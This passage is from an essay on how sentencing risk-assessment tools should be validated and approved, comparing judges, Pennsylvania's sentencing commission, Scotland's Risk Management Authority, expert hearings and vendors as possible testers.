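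| *Loomis*, Wisconsin | Binding in Wisconsin | Caution that the formula is secret | Not required | Not required | Caution that tools need monitoring |
| Model Penal Code, 2017 draft | Template for legislatures | Not part of the reliability condition | Not specified | Not specified | Instruments need support from ongoing research |
| California Standard 4.35 | Advisory | Training for judges, who should consider limitations raised in the case | Not required | Not required | Recommended when risk factors change |
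| EU AI Act | High-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 | Transparency and human oversight | Not required | Testing before release, but no random sample of court cases | Monitoring after release |
| Ontario's main recommendations | Not yet law | Public register and support for the defence | Not specified | Not specified | Oversight by a supervisory body |
| US task force's framework | Voluntary | Questions about complexity, and training for users | Pilot of at least six months, not necessarily randomised | Independent validation on representative data | Every year and after major changes |

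## Who should do the testing: judges, court bodies or outsiders

The proposed safeguard doesn't specify who should test a tool. Read strictly, it could require the judge sentencing the burglar to test it personally, but a looser reading requires the judge only to find out whether someone else has.

### The case for a personal duty

The judge signs the sentence and has to give reasons for it in court. If a judge sends the burglar to prison for 18 months, "the software rated him high risk" is a poor reason when the judge can't explain what the software measures. Judges can also refuse to rely on a score, and even where a statute makes them consider it, they can usually give it little weight.

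*Top Common Mistakes or Misunderstandings in Juvenile Risk Assessment*, an article by Larsen and Broderick for the American prosecutors' association, mentions reports of judges in youth courts who decide entirely on a number without finding out anything about the quality of the assessment, but doesn't estimate how many do this. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts, evidently expects judges to ask questions, since its guide to AI has a section called "Four Questions Every Judge Should Ask About AI".

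A personal duty to check a tool also stops everyone from assuming that someone else has done it, which is a danger when no one is responsible for maintaining the tool, as with OxRec.

### What one judge can't find out

A judge can recalculate a score from a published points table in a few minutes. Checking whether the score predicts reoffending is much harder. Suppose a tool's makers estimate that 50% of people with three points reoffend, when the true figure is 40%. Twenty judges each look up 50 such people they have sentenced, and reject the tool if the reoffending rate in their own sample differs from the estimate by more than ten percentage points. On average, nine judges will reject the tool and 11 will keep it. Even if the estimate were exactly right, two or three would reject it because of an unlucky sample.

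The burglar's sentence would then depend on which cases his judge happened to sample. If the judges pooled their 1,000 cases, they would probably find a rate between 37% and 43%, and could agree that 50% was too high. An institution can pool far more cases. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission followed 131,055 people sentenced between 2004 and 2006 for three years, according to the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument methodology*.

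Judges also lack the training and access needed to test these tools. A 2009 National Research Council report, quoted in Sinha's *Junk Science at Sentencing* (2021), found that judges and lawyers "generally lack the scientific expertise" to evaluate forensic evidence. A judge who had the expertise would still need the tool's formula, which a company may keep secret, and the later criminal records of people sentenced years ago. D'Andrea and Christian doubt that courts have the capacity to oversee AI risk tools continuously, and suggest that Ontario needs a system for assessing and authorising the tools.

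### Why buyers need help

An agency that buys a tool for a whole state may not be able to judge it either. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) argues that algorithms in criminal justice have disappointed mainly because people built them badly. Vendors know more about their products than the agencies that buy them, and may have different interests. Few tools are properly evaluated before use, so a vendor can sell a poor one without the buyer noticing.

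A common mistake is to use a tool that solves the wrong problem. Suppose a county has 100 places on a drug programme and fills them using a tool that predicts who will reoffend. The tool would select the 100 people at highest risk, some of whom would reoffend whatever the county did. The county needs to know whose risk the programme would lower. A judge who saw only the scores would have no reason to suspect a mistake, and a high AUC would not rule it out.

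Ludwig and Mullainathan compare algorithms with drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration requires drug makers to test new drugs in randomised trials before selling them, but in 2021 algorithms faced no similar requirement. The comparison supports testing before use, though a language model, unlike a drug, may change after approval.

### Four possible testers

| | Competence | Independence | Access | Speed |
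| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentencing commission or court administration | High if it employs researchers | Weak if it tests a tool it built | Good access to the state's sentencing records | Ten years from mandate to use in Pennsylvania |
| Inspectorate or certifier | High if it specialises in these tools | High | Depends on its legal powers | Normally two months for a decision in Scotland |
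| Expert hearing | Depends on the experts | Each side has an interest in the result | Whatever the maker discloses or the judge orders | 14 years before the first challenge in Washington, D.C. |
| Vendor | Knows the tool best | Lowest | Has the code, but may lack local outcomes | Can have results ready before the sale |

#### Pennsylvania's sentencing commission

Pennsylvania's legislature told its sentencing commission in 2010 to adopt a risk instrument. WITF's *Almost 10 years in, Pa. commission struggles to agree on sentencing reforms* (2019) reports that the commission introduced its first version in 2015 and started again after advocates objected. Three more proposals failed before the fifth, which took effect in July 2020. Much of the time seems to have gone into arguments over what the instrument should do. Waiting for data can't explain the delay, because the three-year follow-up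 had ended before the legislature gave its instruction.

The process was unusually open. The commission held public hearings, and the legislature could reject the final version within 90 days of its publication in the Pennsylvania Bulletin. The commission's own list of research includes validation studies, the critical review by the Carnegie Mellon students, and two replies from its staff. The commission has since added a revalidation of the instrument to its *Reports and Publications*.

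But the commission was testing its own work, and staff who have spent ten years on an instrument have a reason to defend it. The outside review was valuable partly because the students had no such reason. The commission could be more impartial when it reviewed somebody else's tool. In 2020 it recommended ODARA, a Canadian instrument, for domestic violence cases before trial, and in 2023 it looked at newer validation studies before renewing the recommendation.

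#### Scotland's certifier

The Dutch inspectors were independent and could read the program code, but they examined OxRec only after it had been in use for years. In Scotland, an independent public body, the Risk Management Authority, approves methods before they are used. Under the *Criminal Justice (Scotland) Act 2003*, a court considering a special life sentence for a serious violent or sexual offender can order a risk report. The Authority must accredit both the person who writes the report and the method they use.

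Scottish Ministers' *The Risk Assessment and Minimisation (Accreditation Scheme) (Scotland) Order 2006* (2006) requires anyone who wants approval for a method to provide evidence that it is effective. A committee normally decides within two months, and may limit its approval to particular purposes. Approval lasts at most three years, and the committee can suspend it at any time while considering whether to withdraw it. Anyone may complain, and the authority keeps a public register. The authority's own members and staff may not submit methods for approval.

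The scheme has two weaknesses. The first is that the applicant supplies the evidence, and the order doesn't require an independent study or a test of the software. The committee has two months, which is enough time to read existing research but not to follow people for two years to see whether they reoffend. The second is that when a method loses its approval, earlier reports that used it stay valid unless the committee decides otherwise. If Scotland had approved a method with OxRec's faults, people whose risk was wrongly estimated would not automatically get a new assessment.

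The authority also publishes a directory, *RATED*, to help practitioners choose and apply risk tools. A directory like this would suit a small court without its own researchers. The Council on Criminal Justice's case studies list "available oversight capacity" among the factors that can change whether a technology is suitable.

#### A hearing in Washington, D.C.

In 2018, a 17-year-old known as T.K. expected probation after pleading guilty to a felony. The day before his sentencing, the parties received a report that rated him a high risk for violence. The report used SAVRY, a tool with which an evaluator rates 24 risk factors as low, moderate or high. The prosecutor and the probation agency withdrew their support for probation.

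According to Sinha, the evaluator had counted the same behaviour under more than one factor and added up the elevated factors incorrectly, and her own ratings supported a result of low or, at most, moderate risk. A test of SAVRY on thousands of past cases might not have caught these errors, but T.K.'s lawyers had a strong reason to check his form line by line.

They also seem to have examined the tool itself. AI Now's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) describes what appears to be the same case. The city's youth courts had used the tool since 2004, and nobody had challenged it. The defence found only two studies of its effectiveness, one 20 years old and the other an unpublished master's thesis. AI Now reports that the judge excluded the assessment because nobody had validated it sufficiently. According to Sinha, the judge noted that Rule 702, the federal rule on expert evidence, doesn't apply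 at sentencing. Both accounts could be right if the judge chose to use a similar test though no rule required it.

In *Proving the Future in Criminal Cases*, Slobogin (2025) argues that courts should apply the rules on expert evidence to predictions of dangerousness at sentencing. Those rules would also let a judge appoint a neutral expert, which would help when the defence can't afford one. Sinha would apply Rule 702 only to evidence that supports a harsher sentence, so that defendants could still offer whatever might help them. She accepts that hearings would add cost and delay, and that judges have often applied the rule laxly at trials, especially to prosecutors' evidence.

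Hearings work best as a backup to other testing. Most defence lawyers lack the time or expertise to challenge a tool, as the 14 years without a challenge in Washington suggest. A successful challenge also comes too late for people the courts have already sentenced, and another trial judge may reach a different conclusion about the same tool.

#### The vendor's own studies

The vendor can test a tool before anyone else has seen it. A New York court accepted DNA software even though its developer had taken part in the studies. Garrett and Rudin criticise the ruling because it required the defence to show a "particularized" need to see the code. A defendant can hardly do that without knowing what is wrong with the code.

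Although developers sometimes publish unflattering results, as OxRec's did about its Dutch estimates, their studies tend to report better performance than other people's, so a buyer should also look for independent studies. Models for Change's *Review of Evidence-Based and Promising Risk/Needs Assessment Tools for Juvenile Justice* recommends two independent studies of a tool's predictions and two independent tests of whether different assessors give the same person similar scores. That is a sensible minimum for choosing a tool, though it would not have caught OxRec's software faults.

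### Dividing the work

One workable arrangement is for an institution to evaluate the tool statistically while the judge assesses the individual case. The institution would test the tool before courts use it, publish the results and have the power to suspend it. It should not be the body that built the tool or the agency that depends on it. In Pennsylvania, for example, the sentencing commission could keep developing the tool while a separate certifier decided whether courts may use it.

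Whoever has the power to suspend a tool must be able to use it quickly. The Dutch probation service kept using OxRec for months after learning of its faults, because stopping would have disrupted its officers' work. An outside body with no reports to finish would have found it easier to suspend the tool. For a language model, the Scottish maximum approval period of three years would be far too long, and approval should also end whenever the vendor changes the version.

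The published results should be short enough for a judge to read before a hearing. They would cover what the tool predicts and over what period, whom the testers studied, and how often people with each score reoffended. The judge then checks whether the tool fits the defendant. Slobogin's account of what makes a prediction relevant supplies most of the questions:

- Does the tool predict the harm that matters here? COMPAS counts misdemeanour assaults as violent offences, so a high score for violence may refer to a shove in a bar.
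- Does it cover the right period? The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide estimates risk over seven and ten years, which is little help in choosing between 12 and 18 months for a burglar.
- Did the testers study people like this defendant? If nearly all of them were men, a woman's score deserves less weight.
- Could something short of prison reduce the risk? Many tools rely mainly on facts that can't change, such as past convictions, and so can't answer this.

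None of these questions requires statistical training. The judge should also make sure the defence has seen the recorded facts, since the burglar is most likely to know that the missed court date isn't his.

Finally, the judge records in one or two sentences how the score affected the sentence, for example: "I gave the score little weight because two of its five points come from his age, which I treat as a reason for leniency." Such notes can turn into stock phrases, as they did when Kentucky's judges had to justify cash bail, so the judge should also list on the form which recorded facts someone checked and what they checked them against. The institution can then collect the answers and look for patterns. If 30 judges in one month report that a defendant's record includes someone else's missed court date, the fault is probably in the records system.

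Under this arrangement, each judge still has a personal duty to give no weight to a tool without current approval, which any judge can do. In a state with no testing body, a judge could appoint an expert or, more realistically, sentence without the score.

### Approval can make people careless

If a tool has been officially certified, a judge may see little point in checking whether it suits a particular defendant. The case in Washington makes this a reasonable fear. Courts there assumed for years that somebody had rigorously validated the tool they used, but AI Now reports that this was untrue.

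That case also shows that two weak studies can make people complacent, so abolishing approval would not remove the problem. A public register would at least have let T.K.'s lawyers look up the evidence instead of hunting for it, and an expiry date would have forced someone to re-examine it before 2018.

The wording of an approval probably matters too. "Approved for sentencing" encourages a judge to accept the score without further thought, while "Of 100 people with this score, 48 did not reoffend; not tested on women" gives the judge information to apply to the case. It is unknown whether judges would make better use of the more detailed wording. The institution could find out by planting errors in mock files and comparing how many of the errors judges catch under each wording.

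### The judges whom nobody tests

Strict testing could also keep out a tool that predicts reoffending better than the judges it would advise. Judges do not have to prove that they predict it well. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a study in which judges in Essex County, New Jersey, recorded their predictions for 960 defendants in 1977 and 1978. Twenty years later, the correlation between the predictions and actual reoffending was only about 0.2, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

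Irrelevant things influence judges as well. In Louisiana, judges gave sentences about 6% longer after Louisiana State University's football team lost a game it was expected to win, and the effect was larger among judges who had studied there. Courts that test whether a defendant's name changes a language model's output seldom test their judges for irrelevant influences.

Some rules that judges already use have had little testing too. Pennsylvania's sentencing guidelines sort defendants by a "prior record score" based on their earlier offences. Carnegie Mellon University's Block Center examined sentences from 2001 to 2019 and found that this score was not a reliable proxy for the risk of reoffending. The score may still serve other purposes, such as punishing repeat offenders more severely. But a judge who rejected a new risk tool and used the prior record score to guess who was dangerous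 would still be relying on a doubtful predictor.

Delay therefore has a downside. If a tool would prevent five wrong decisions in every 100, a county that sentences 2,000 people a year forgoes 100 better decisions for each year of testing. But if the tool would cause five more wrong decisions in every 100, using it untested harms 100 people a year. The county doesn't know before testing whether the tool would help or harm. The Essex County figure also leaves less room for improvement than it seems to. If about half of the defendants reoffended, a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.61, within the range of 0.57 to 0.75 found for sentencing tools. The comparison is rough because the follow-up periods differ, but a court can't assume that any given tool would predict reoffending better than its judges.

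Ludwig and Mullainathan add that bias is easier to find and correct in an algorithm than in a person. They point to a bail tool for New York City that their own research centre helped to build. It recommended release for 83.9% of Black defendants and 83.5% of white defendants, but after the judges' decisions there was a gap of three percentage points in favour of white defendants. Somebody still has to check the algorithm, however. The previous tool, in use from 2003 until the new one arrived 16 years later, showed signs of being miscalibrated by race.

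The fairest response is to hold the tool and the judges to the same test. During a shadow trial, judges could write down how likely they think each defendant is to reoffend, as the Essex County judges did, while the tool's scores stay hidden. The institution would then compare both sets of predictions with what happened, and approve the tool if it did better than the judges, even if it made many mistakes. Quick checks of the software and the recorded facts should come first, because they take days and a tool that applies the wrong formula shouldn't be approved, however it compares with the judges.
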